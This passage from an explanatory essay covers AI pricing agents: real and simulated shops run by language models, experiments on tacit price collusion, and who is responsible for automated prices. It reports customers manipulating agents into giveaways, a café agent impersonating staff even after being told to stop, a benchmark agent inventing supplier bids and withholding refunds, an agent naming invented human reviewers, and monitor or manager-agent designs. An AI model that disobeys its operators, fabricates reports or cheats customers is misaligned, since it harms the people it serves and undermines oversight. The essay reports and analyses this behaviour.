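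Finally, Zalando's category managers didn't know that anyone was blocking their overrides, so they couldn't change their behaviour in response. That made the comparison fair, but the experiments can't show what managers would do under a permanent block. Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people put less effort into gathering information when their decisions count for less. A manager who knows that the software will ignore half of her proposals may stop following fashion so closely, and the better half, which it still uses, would then get worse too.

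## How well do language-model agents set prices on their own?

In public trials up to August 2026, language-model agents set mostly reasonable prices for ordinary customers but did much worse with customers who argued. A language-model agent also reads customers' messages, bargains with suppliers and orders stock, so anyone who can write to it can try to change a price, whereas only employees could do that with Zalando's software.

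### How a customer can talk down a price

Someone who wants a kettle can influence a forecast-and-optimise system only by buying or not buying, and she goes without a kettle while she holds out for a lower price. With a language-model agent, she can write that the shop across the road charges €38. That may be useful information that older software would have missed, or it may be a lie that took her no effort to type. An agent that ignored all such messages would be safe from lies but would lose much of the benefit of being able to read.

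An agent that refuses most improper requests may still grant one if a customer keeps asking. If it refuses an improper discount 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who asks 20 times in different words has about a 64% chance of getting it. If it refuses 99% of the time, her chance is still about 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a message that works for one customer may well work for the next one who copies it.

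If ordinary code enforces a price floor of €36, the agent can't sell for less, whatever the customer writes. Telling the agent never to go below €36 is weaker, because the model receives both that instruction and the customer's message as text. Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see how they fail, had seven office vending machines running by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The report lists giving discounts against explicit instructions among the agents' common mistakes.

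### Anthropic's office shop

The best-known trial, Project Vend, began in 2025 at Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was told to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to instructions quoted in part by the programmer Willison (2025) in *Project Vend*. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

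The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, employees had started ordering tungsten cubes as a novelty, and the agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The biggest drop in the shop's value came when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Customers on Slack also persuaded it to issue discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

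Eagerness to please doesn't explain all of the agent's pricing mistakes. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85. The agent raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out.

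The agent gave Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, so the discount in effect cut nearly every price by a quarter. If a $3 drink costs the shop $1.80, the discount reduces the profit on it from $1.20 to $0.45, and the shop has to sell almost three times as many to earn the same amount. The agent conceded the point and sensibly announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

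### Can one agent supervise another?

Anthropic changed many things at once for the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (December 2025). It moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the agent's instructions. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. The agent could check suppliers' prices in a web browser, collect payment before ordering, and look up past dealings with customers. Anthropic also prompted it to research the price and delivery time before answering any request for a new product.

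The most unusual addition was a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, as the shopkeeper's manager. It set sales targets, and one of its messages required its own approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a margin below 50%. Concessions to customers changed a good deal after it arrived:

| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
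| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Cutting discounts by 80% while tripling refunds may not have saved any money. Suppose an item sells for $20. A 20% discount costs the shop $4, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item costs $20. The shop then saves $3.20 for each discount it used to give, but spends an extra $40 for each refund it used to give. Leaving aside credits and giveaways, it gains only if it had been giving more than 12.5 discounts for every refund. Anthropic doesn't publish the starting numbers, but it says the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager.

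The manager agent approved roughly 89% of the shopkeeper agent's requests to go easy on a customer and refused more than a hundred. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a boss who knows less than her subordinate will rubber-stamp requests. Here the more likely reason for the high approval rate is that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of the same blind spots.

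Suppose the shopkeeper accepts one bad deal in ten, and a reviewer independently misses one in ten. Only one bad deal in a hundred then gets past both. If the reviewer made the same mistakes as the shopkeeper, it would approve every bad deal the shopkeeper accepted, and one in ten would still get through. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

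In one deployment with two agents working under a third, Andon Labs saw no attempt in several months to sidestep the manager's decisions. Making one agent answer to another was quite easy, but it didn't give the senior agent better judgement. Left to themselves, the agents also egged each other on. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the shopkeeper and its manager had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

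Andon Labs also uses language models that only monitor agents. They read short, overlapping stretches of an agent's messages and report obvious misconduct as it happens. Reading short stretches saves money, but the monitor often lacks the information to check whether a message is true. It could flag a $5 laptop from the price alone, but it could flag a $40 cube only if it also had the $60 price the shop paid. A line of code that compares price with cost is a cheaper and more reliable way to catch sales below cost than a second model.

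### Which change made the difference?

Loss-making weeks became rare as the second phase went on. Anthropic credits much of this to the required checks, which made quotes higher and delivery times longer but more realistic. This is plausible, since the agent had priced the cubes without first looking up their cost.

The design can't confirm this, though, because Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout and says there was no clean break between the phases. During the same months, it opened shops in New York and London and added a separate agent to design branded merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from some cubes. The employees buying the products had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

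The newer model alone was probably not enough. In Andon Labs' August 2025 report, none of the agents had earned a meaningful profit, and those running Claude Sonnet 4 still made some of the worst deals. To measure the manager's contribution, Anthropic could have switched it off in alternate weeks. Testing every combination of new model, new tools, required checks and manager would take 16 versions of the shop, which is more practical in a simulation than in an office.

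### Customers who try to break the shop

The customers at Andon Labs' machines worked at AI and technology companies, and at most sites they tried to trick the agent several times a day. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the $50,000 of credit he was buying. After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled Happy Hour orders. It estimated that the goods would have cost about $493,000 and brought in $40.

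How much an agent can give away in one deal matters more than how often customers trick it. If customers try to trick a shop's agent twice a day and 99% of attempts fail, they will still succeed about seven times a year. Those losses would total less than $150 if each customer could win only a $20 item, but a single success could bankrupt the shop if a customer could win $50,000 of credit. A firm should therefore cap what the agent can give away in one transaction before spending much on making it harder to fool.

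Anthropic noticed that its own staff were trying fewer tricks, so it gave the shop to reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. They tested both the first-phase and second-phase setups, and Anthropic acknowledges that they found creative ways to get free goods. The newsroom was a harder test than the office because Anthropic didn't control it and the reporters were new to the shop. Because the reporters were trying to beat the agent, the test would overstate the losses from ordinary customers. Anthropic's account doesn't compare the reporters' success against the two setups, so it doesn't show whether the manager and the new procedures helped the agent resist their tricks.

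A public web shop would have mostly honest customers, but far more of them, and they could share any trick that worked. Anthropic says it added no new technical defences against manipulation in the second phase. In its office, the damage was limited because the agent could not pay for purchases without going through a person. The agent could promise almost any price, but somebody would see the order before the shop bought the goods.

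### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop selling books, candles, prints and snacks in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent, called Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to run the shop, which has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, opening hours and prices, and hired two full-time workers.

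Axel Backlund, one of the founders, told Observer that the agent has set prices well, but he has a stake in the project and gave no figures. The setting may have helped as much as the newer model. Customers in the shop deal with human attendants, so they have less room to bargain than customers in a Slack channel, although the agent does have an email address and a phone line.

The agent estimated monthly operating costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. It also calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. That is $15,000 a month, close to the estimated costs. But after rent, only $6,800 of those costs is left to cover two full-time employees and everything else, so the estimate probably doesn't include much stock. If it includes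 none, and goods cost half of what they sell for, the shop needs sales of about $28,600 a month, or over $950 a day. The agent may have set its break-even point at about half the true figure.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that the agent expected a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The founders were right, as the shop still hadn't made a profit in mid-August, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pricing probably isn't the main reason. With sales of $7,000 a month, the agent would have to double every price without losing a customer just to bring in $14,300. Without a similar shop under a human manager to compare it with, nobody can tell how much of the loss the agent caused.

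Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 with another agent, Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Mona set the menu prices, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Backlund put the first week's sales at 10,000 kronor, or about $1,068. By the time the Associated Press reported on it in May, the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). Careless buying can lose money even when menu prices are sensible, and Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

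The founders kept more control than "run by AI" suggests. They chose the business, the goal and the model, signed the lease, and can switch to a better model when one comes out. Andon Labs legally employs the staff of both businesses and guarantees their pay. In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Andon Market's agent claims that it does most of its pricing and ordering without human input and asks a "Board" about strategic uncertainties.

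The agent decides when to escalate, so this arrangement works only if the agent recognises that it needs help. Stan describes a case in which it didn't. The agent had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A minimum margin that exists only in an agent's notes could lapse the same way, much as the first office shop's decision to end discount codes did.

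### Simulated shops

Tests in real shops are slow and can't be repeated exactly, so Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The agent orders stock, sets prices, handles refund requests and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

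| Model | Setting | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alone | Just under $5,500 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Alone | $7,524 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Alone | Just over $8,000 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | $11,182 | 18% |

The Gemini and Opus 4.6 scores come from Futurism, and the April 2026 GPT-5.5 score comes from the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported the Opus 5 result in August. The Opus 5 agent had competitors, so its balance isn't strictly comparable with the others or with the human estimate, which was calculated rather than obtained by having a person play the game.

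A newer model doesn't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the earlier Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Its results improved a lot when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned before acting. The company suspects that long reasoning filled the model's limited working memory, forcing it to summarise its records more often and lose details. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 also scored below Opus 4.7, at every level of reasoning.

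A final balance depends on many skills besides pricing, so it is a crude measure of how well a model sets prices. Andon Labs' description of Opus 4.8 is more informative. In a market where customers nearly always bought the cheapest drink, the agent priced Coke well above its rivals and kept it there after sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning". A forecast-and-optimise system would have recorded a week of no sales at that price and lowered its estimate of demand. BCG's design, in which the language model calls a separate pricing engine, would guard against this error as long as the model couldn't ignore the engine's result.

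The office agents of 2025 were too generous to customers, while some of the stronger models in 2026 have been too hard on them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 reached its record balance while inventing supplier bids, ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, and breaking agreements with rival agents. The benchmark counts the money from an unpaid refund toward the agent's balance. A real shop might lose the customer, but the agent's objective didn't account for that. Fable 5 sometimes justified skipping a payment by saying the customers were simulated, so these agents might treat real customers better, though it would be unwise to rely on that.

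### Mistakes that a better model won't fix

Better models and tools seem to have reduced some pricing errors. Sonnet 3.7 quoted prices for cubes without checking what they cost. In the second phase, the shop ran on Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and reliably set prices that included a profit margin for customers who dealt with it in good faith. There is reason to expect that more capable models will also stop selling trucks for $1, since no sensible employee would do that.

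A capable employee would have made some of the other mistakes too. Slack originally showed Andon Labs' agents only a user's name. Some customers created profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A cleverer agent might have found the price suspicious, but it still couldn't have told the employee from the impostors. The order didn't go through because a person had to approve the purchase. The remedy is to tie the authority to change prices to a verified account, and to limit what even that account can approve.

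The shopkeeper at Anthropic's office also got confused about who was in charge. While employees were voting on a name for the manager agent, one of them convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a large group had backed a colleague's suggestion. The shopkeeper then announced that this colleague, Mihir, was the chief executive, and Anthropic had to restore the manager agent, Seymour Cash, to the role. The chief executive had to approve all financial decisions, so a customer would have controlled the shop's pricing rules if the change had stood. The choice of chief executive should be a setting that only the owner can change.

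An agent may also disobey people whose authority over it is clear. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café's agent impersonated an Andon Labs employee in emails about an alcohol licence. After the company told it to stop, it impersonated a different employee. The software around an agent therefore has to enforce any rule that matters, whether the rule concerns emails or discounts.

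Asking an agent who approved its prices is no substitute for such controls. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson asked an office agent running gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, who made sure that its prices were fair. It described a pricing and finance team that reviewed every change, and when he asked for names, it named four people who did not exist.

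## What happens when rival firms' pricing agents meet?

A shop that cuts the price of a kettle from €50 to €45 usually expects to win customers before its rival responds. If the rival also has a pricing agent, the agent may match the cut within minutes, and the extra customers never arrive. When both agents take this into account, both prices may stay where they are. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

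### Why nobody undercuts

In Normann and colleagues' experiment, two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing, to 60 customers. Each customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper firm. If both firms charge 4, they split the customers and earn 120 each per round. If one firm drops to 3 while the other stays at 4, it gets all 60 customers and earns 180.

If the market lasted one round, undercutting would pay. Suppose instead that the rival responds to an undercut by charging 1 in the next round, after which both firms go back to 4. The firm that undercut earns 180 and then, sharing the market at a price of 1, only 30. That makes 210 over two rounds, when leaving the price alone would have earned 240. If δ is the weight a firm gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's, keeping the price at 4 is better when

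120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ,

which means δ has to be at least two-thirds. If the rival would respond by giving the product away for ever, one-third is enough.

A third firm makes it much harder to keep prices high. Each firm then earns only 80 at the high price but could still take 180 by undercutting, and the threat of one round of low prices is too mild to prevent that for any δ up to 1. Fast reactions make high prices easier to keep, because if a rival's software responds within an hour, an undercut brings in only an hour of extra sales. Frequent price changes are one of the usual reasons for handing pricing to software, so undercutting pays least in the markets that best suit pricing agents.

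No manager has to intend any of this. But the software would have to find such a strategy, and for a long time it wasn't clear that it could.

### From Q-learning to language models

The modern worry that pricing algorithms could learn to collude began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The researchers had Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, compete on price repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to sustain the higher prices by punishing price cuts with a limited period of low prices, followed by a gradual return to high ones.

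Sceptics replied that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and that a competitor could easily exploit a firm that used it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether agents without those drawbacks would do the same. They put two GPT-4 agents into nearly the same market as Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices, its own sales and its own profit for the last 100 rounds, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It had no description of demand and no hint that the other seller was a computer, and it could communicate with the other agent only through its price.

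The demand formula and benchmarks in Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, can be used to calculate what was at stake. The figures below are in euros and assume a unit cost of €1.

| Prices | Units one firm sells | Its profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €1.47, the competitive price | 47 | €22 |
| Both charge €1.93, the price a monopolist owning both would choose | 36 | €34 |
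| One charges €1.66 while the other stays at €1.93 | 62 for the cheaper firm | €41 for the cheaper firm, €20 for the other |

Fish and colleagues told both agents to maximize the user's long-run profit, and tried two endings to the instructions. One repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each ending, prices finished above the competitive level on average. Prices were much higher with the first ending, occasionally even above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn.

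A manager could have written either sentence without thinking about competition. The undercutting wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. In their notes, they wrote more about keeping prices steady under the profit wording and more about testing lower prices under the undercutting wording. The undercutting wording didn't work by teaching them anything new, because agents with the profit wording also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

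The notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about €0.04. Replacing the plans with sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount, so the replacement alone is unlikely to explain the changes.

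It is less clear whether the agents held prices up by the threat of retaliation. With the profit wording, a €1 cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 10 cents by the other in the next round, and if the first cut were permanent, the response would build to about 20 cents. In this market, expecting a response of that size would justify a price of only about €1.56. The regression may miss sharper reactions to large cuts. The agents may also have been missing profits that a rival more willing to cut prices could have earned.

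GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with GPT-5.2. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the two wordings, but at lower prices. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The effect of the wording has therefore been more consistent across models than the near-monopoly prices.

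### Small settings, different markets

Two copies of the same model with the same instructions are unusually well matched. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and varied one thing at a time. They made an agent "patient" or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
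|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent with a frozen strategy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
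| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller didn't help buyers either, although the agents took longer to settle. The competitive price normally falls as sellers join a market, so part of the jump to 36% may come from a lower starting point. Keppo and colleagues say that pairing a language model with Q-learning "disrupts collusion entirely". That overstates the result, because prices in that market can still end up 8% too high.

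A sensible way to stop an agent from overcharging buyers this week is to include later profit from returning customers in its objective. But that patience also gives the agent a reason not to compete for a rival's customers.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) varies the software around the model. In its market, unlike Fish and colleagues', the cheaper seller takes every customer. In one set-up, the model receives the full list of past prices, including the rival's, and sets a price every round. Two of these agents kept prices well above cost. In another, the model receives a summary of its own results once every 25 rounds and gives a range of prices with a probability for each, and ordinary code uses those probabilities to draw the price. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

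The second set-up changes several things at once, so it's hard to tell which change matters most. Its main practical advantage is that it makes far fewer calls to the model and so costs less to run. An engineer who switches to it to cut computing costs could therefore change the market price without the pricing department knowing.

Hiding a rival's prices from a pricing agent doesn't reliably stop the agents from charging more than cost. Bichler and colleagues matched an agent that could read everything with one that couldn't see its rival's price. The first agent sometimes set a very high price, and the second learned from its own sales how far below that price to stay to win the customers. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both agents charged more than cost, though neither price settled.

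### Rules designed by people, and by models

A seller can also choose a fixed pricing rule and leave it running. Hillenbrand and colleagues had 966 people, in 483 pairs, design such rules on their copy of a commercial control panel. Each pair played five games of 50 rounds, and nobody could change a rule during a game. In each round, prices could range from 2 to 10, and the seller with the lower price made the only sale. The experiment varied the help shown on the screen.

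| Help on the screen | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that repeated it | 4.15 |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| The warning and one button for a price-matching rule | 5.28 |

The neutral chatbot made no reliable difference, but the other four kinds of help all raised prices. Repricing companies already give their customers similar advice. The last version gave the strongest advice, telling both sellers that they would earn more if each pressed the button and started at 10. This resembles a software supplier coordinating its own customers, but even then only 40% of the rules were price-matching.

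Much of the increase came from both sellers getting the same help. When Hillenbrand and colleagues replayed the first-game rules from the one-button version against rules that people had designed without help, prices were 0.63 higher than usual, compared with 1.85 higher in the original pairs. A seller who takes a vendor's advice on price wars therefore raises prices a little, and much more if the rival uses the same vendor.

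They then gave the design task to language models and told them to maximise their own average profit. Llama 3.3, the oldest model they tried, produced lower prices than people did. GLM-5 with extended reasoning produced higher prices than any group of people, mostly by starting high and matching the rival. Hillenbrand and colleagues also ran 75 pairs covering every match-up of the five model set-ups, including each against itself. The average across these pairs was 3.55, about the same as for people without help. It rose to 5.20 where both models used extended reasoning, though there were only 15 such pairs. If a shop owner and her competitor each ask a capable model for a good repricing rule, both may well get one that never starts a price war.

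### An algorithm that people could turn down

All these agents and rules set prices without human involvement once they started. In a real firm, somebody decides whether to use the software and may be able to overrule it. Normann and colleagues' experiment with 300 participants is the best evidence on what difference that human control makes.

The experiment used the 60-customer market described above and an algorithm that had learned to collude in it. The algorithm charges 4 as long as both sellers do. After any undercut, it charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. A third of the participants set prices without the algorithm, a third could let it set their prices for a whole game, and a third could take its prices as advice. Everyone played five games, and each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another. Participants who could use the algorithm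 saw how much it had earned for people in an earlier experiment.

| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Recommendation mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who took the algorithm | – | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, final game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

In the first game, full delegation led to the high prices that competition authorities fear. By the last game, prices were lowest where people had the most help from a collusive algorithm and highest where they had none.

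Under full delegation, two participants who both handed over their pricing always reached the maximum price and each earned 120 a round. But after the first game, both had delegated in only about a quarter of pairs. In about half, only one had, and many of the people who still set their own prices had worked out the algorithm's routine. They undercut it at 3, charged 1 in the next round to reset it, and undercut it again. This earns them an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from charging 4, and leaves the other person with 15.

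These participants had practised against the algorithm and knew that cooperating paid better, so Normann and colleagues think they wanted to beat their opponent more than they wanted the money. Firms may be less spiteful than people in a laboratory, though a manager whose bonus depends on market share has a similar motive. People who had delegated and been undercut became less willing to delegate again, even though on average they would still have earned more by delegating, whether or not their opponent did.

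In recommendation mode, participants' overrides kept prices low. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, participants charged more in roughly a third to two-fifths of cases. Each override, however sensible it seemed, prolonged the low prices, because the algorithm would recommend 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1. Participants also often ignored recommendations to charge 4. Even when both sellers had adopted the algorithm, prices averaged only about 2.5.

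A person with an override won't necessarily protect customers. Nobody in the experiment was trying to, and people were good at tacit collusion too: without an algorithm, pairs learned over five games to hold prices at 3.12 out of a possible 4. Prices stayed down because of a mismatch between a rigid strategy and people who wouldn't stick to it. A firm could remove that mismatch by training its staff to follow the software or by taking away the override.

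### From the laboratory to the petrol station

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, provides the main evidence from a real market. Normann and colleagues report that it found significantly higher margins in two-station markets where both stations used a pricing algorithm. Where only one did, margins were about the same as under human pricing.

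A rise in margins that appears only when both rival stations have the software suggests that competition between them had weakened, because better demand forecasting alone should help a station whatever its rival is using. The pattern doesn't show how competition weakened. The two rivals might have bought the same pricing engine from an outside supplier. The programs may also have been fairly simple, since Friberg found hardly any AI at Swedish stations.

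Fish and colleagues also cite Adams and colleagues' finding that American firms that adopted AI pricing later increased their markups faster. Weaker competition and better pricing could explain this equally well. No comparable evidence exists yet for language-model agents. Keppo and colleagues note Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but they consider such systems too new to have produced public data on any scale.

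Several features of the simulations make collusion easier than it would be for most shops. There are usually two sellers, costs and demand seldom change, and no new sellers enter the market. A real seller that loses customers may not know whether a rival undercut it or demand fell, which makes it hard to know when to carry out a threat to punish undercutting.

Time is another obstacle, though less of one than it used to be. Bichler and colleagues ran seven conventional learning methods against one another, and most pairings ended up at competitive prices. But when neither method used the rival's price to calculate what other prices would have earned, a typical pairing took about 600,000 rounds to get there. At one price change an hour, that is 68 years, and any real market would have changed greatly long before then. Fish and colleagues' agents needed no training and ran for 300 rounds, which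 would take less than a fortnight at the same pace.

A market may also contain a seller who still sets prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that one such person can be enough to bring prices down. In their model the cheapest of N sellers wins every sale, and prices run from 0, the cost, to 1. If a seller with no more than the median profit drops its agent and follows a simple strategy that does about as well over time as the best single price, the average market price can be at most

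(1 + ln N) / N.

With two sellers this allows a price of 0.85, so it gives very little protection. With five sellers the price is 0.52, and with twenty it is 0.20. The protection therefore comes mainly in crowded markets, which need it least. It also disappears if the agents can change strategy according to who has dropped out. And contrary to the model's assumption, Normann and colleagues' participants learned to stop undercutting when they set prices by hand.

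Tacit collusion between agents is therefore a serious risk where two or three sellers watch each other closely and use similar software, as neighbouring petrol stations might. The risk looks remote when thirty sellers offer the same kettle.

### What might bring prices down

Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents. The first, a warning in their instructions, lowered prices but left some above the competitive level.

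The second subtracted expected damages from the agents' profits. If a court catches one overcharge in ten and awards three times the harm, for example, each euro of overcharge costs the firm 30 cents on average. Subtracting damages brought prices under the profit wording close to the competitive level and removed the reliable difference between the two wordings. Damages have an advantage over a fixed fine because they grow with the overcharge. In the theory of cartels that Garra draws on, a fixed fine alone doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on.

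The third remedy, adding a seller that set prices at random, had the largest effect. It pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for a market that includes such a seller. It's hard to see who would pay for a seller like this, but the result suggests that an unpredictable competitor can lower prices more than a warning can.

These experiments were small and used one inexpensive model, but the ranking of the three measures is plausible. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes firms will fix the problem themselves, because adding a warning worked least well and is the only one of the three a firm can take alone.

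### What a manager can see

Suppose a manager at one of the two firms in Fish and colleagues' market has told her agent to maximise long-run profit, with a floor of €1 and a ceiling of €2.50. Over some months its price drifts from €1.47 to €1.93. Every price is within the limits, and no single change is large enough to need her approval. Each change has a sensible reason in the log, and profit is up by half in the monthly report. She has never spoken to her competitor. If she had asked GPT-4 beforehand whether its pricing advice would lead her to collude, it would probably have answered no, as it did when Fish and colleagues asked.

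When two booksellers' pricing rules pushed the price of a book about flies into the millions, the fault was obvious and nobody was buying. In this case buyers are paying the higher prices, and nothing in either firm's own records looks wrong. Together the two firms sell 73 units a round, down from 94, but each sees only its own sales, and anyone would expect those to fall after a price rise.

The cause also lies partly in the rival's agent. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices ended up 22% above the competitive level when a patient agent faced another patient agent, and 10% above when it faced a short-sighted one. The manager could keep every setting the same and still see market prices change because a rival edited one sentence in its agent's instructions. Reviewing her own system would not reveal that edit.

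She can get a clue by cutting the price to €1.66 for a single round, chosen at random. She would sell 62 units instead of 36 and earn €41 instead of €34. If an agent meant to maximise profit repeatedly passes up a gain like that, it is either making a mistake or pricing as though the rival would retaliate. In a real market the test may be hard to run, because the rival's software could match the cut before enough customers noticed it. She may also not want to know the answer, because going back to the competitive price would cost her firm about €11 a round and reduce her bonus, if that depends on profit.

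The choices that most affect the outcome are ones she could make in advance: how far ahead the agent looks, which of its rivals' prices it can read, what it is told about price cuts, and whether it comes from the same vendor as the competitor's. Most firms would treat these as technical details and leave them to an engineer or a supplier.

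## Who answers for a price that no person chose?

When an engineer or supplier picks the settings and software picks the price, it can be hard to say afterwards who was responsible. Suppose a shop buys a kettle for €30 and normally sells it for €50. One night, the company that sends the shop its rivals' prices reports one as €4.60 instead of €46. The shop's agent has a rule to undercut the cheapest rival by ten cents, and by morning customers have bought 200 kettles at €4.50. The shop has lost €5,100 on them.

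People asking who is responsible for this may mean any of four things:

- **Who caused it?** The data company made the error, and somebody at the shop wrote a rule that follows any rival's price.
- **Who could have prevented it?** A pricing manager could have set a floor months earlier, even if she was asleep that night.
- **Who must compensate whom?** That depends on contracts and law. The shop may owe customers something if it cancels their orders, and the data company may owe the shop.
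- **Who must explain it?** Probably an engineer who can read the logs, whether or not she did anything wrong.

An insurer pays for accidents it didn't cause, so a duty to pay doesn't imply blame. Philosophers who worry about automated decisions are mostly concerned with blame, which depends on who caused the harm and who could have prevented it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from a common view that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and are free to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect. The operator is therefore responsible for the result if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

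In Matthias's example, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve on average, but couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias bases his general conclusion on five premises, some of which fit pricing agents better than others.

| Matthias's premise | How well it fits pricing agents |
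|---|---|
| Programmers no longer know exactly what their programs contain, so they can't check them for errors. | True of neural networks and language models, but anyone can read a fixed repricing rule. |
| The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour after it leaves the programmer. | True of agents that learn from sales. |
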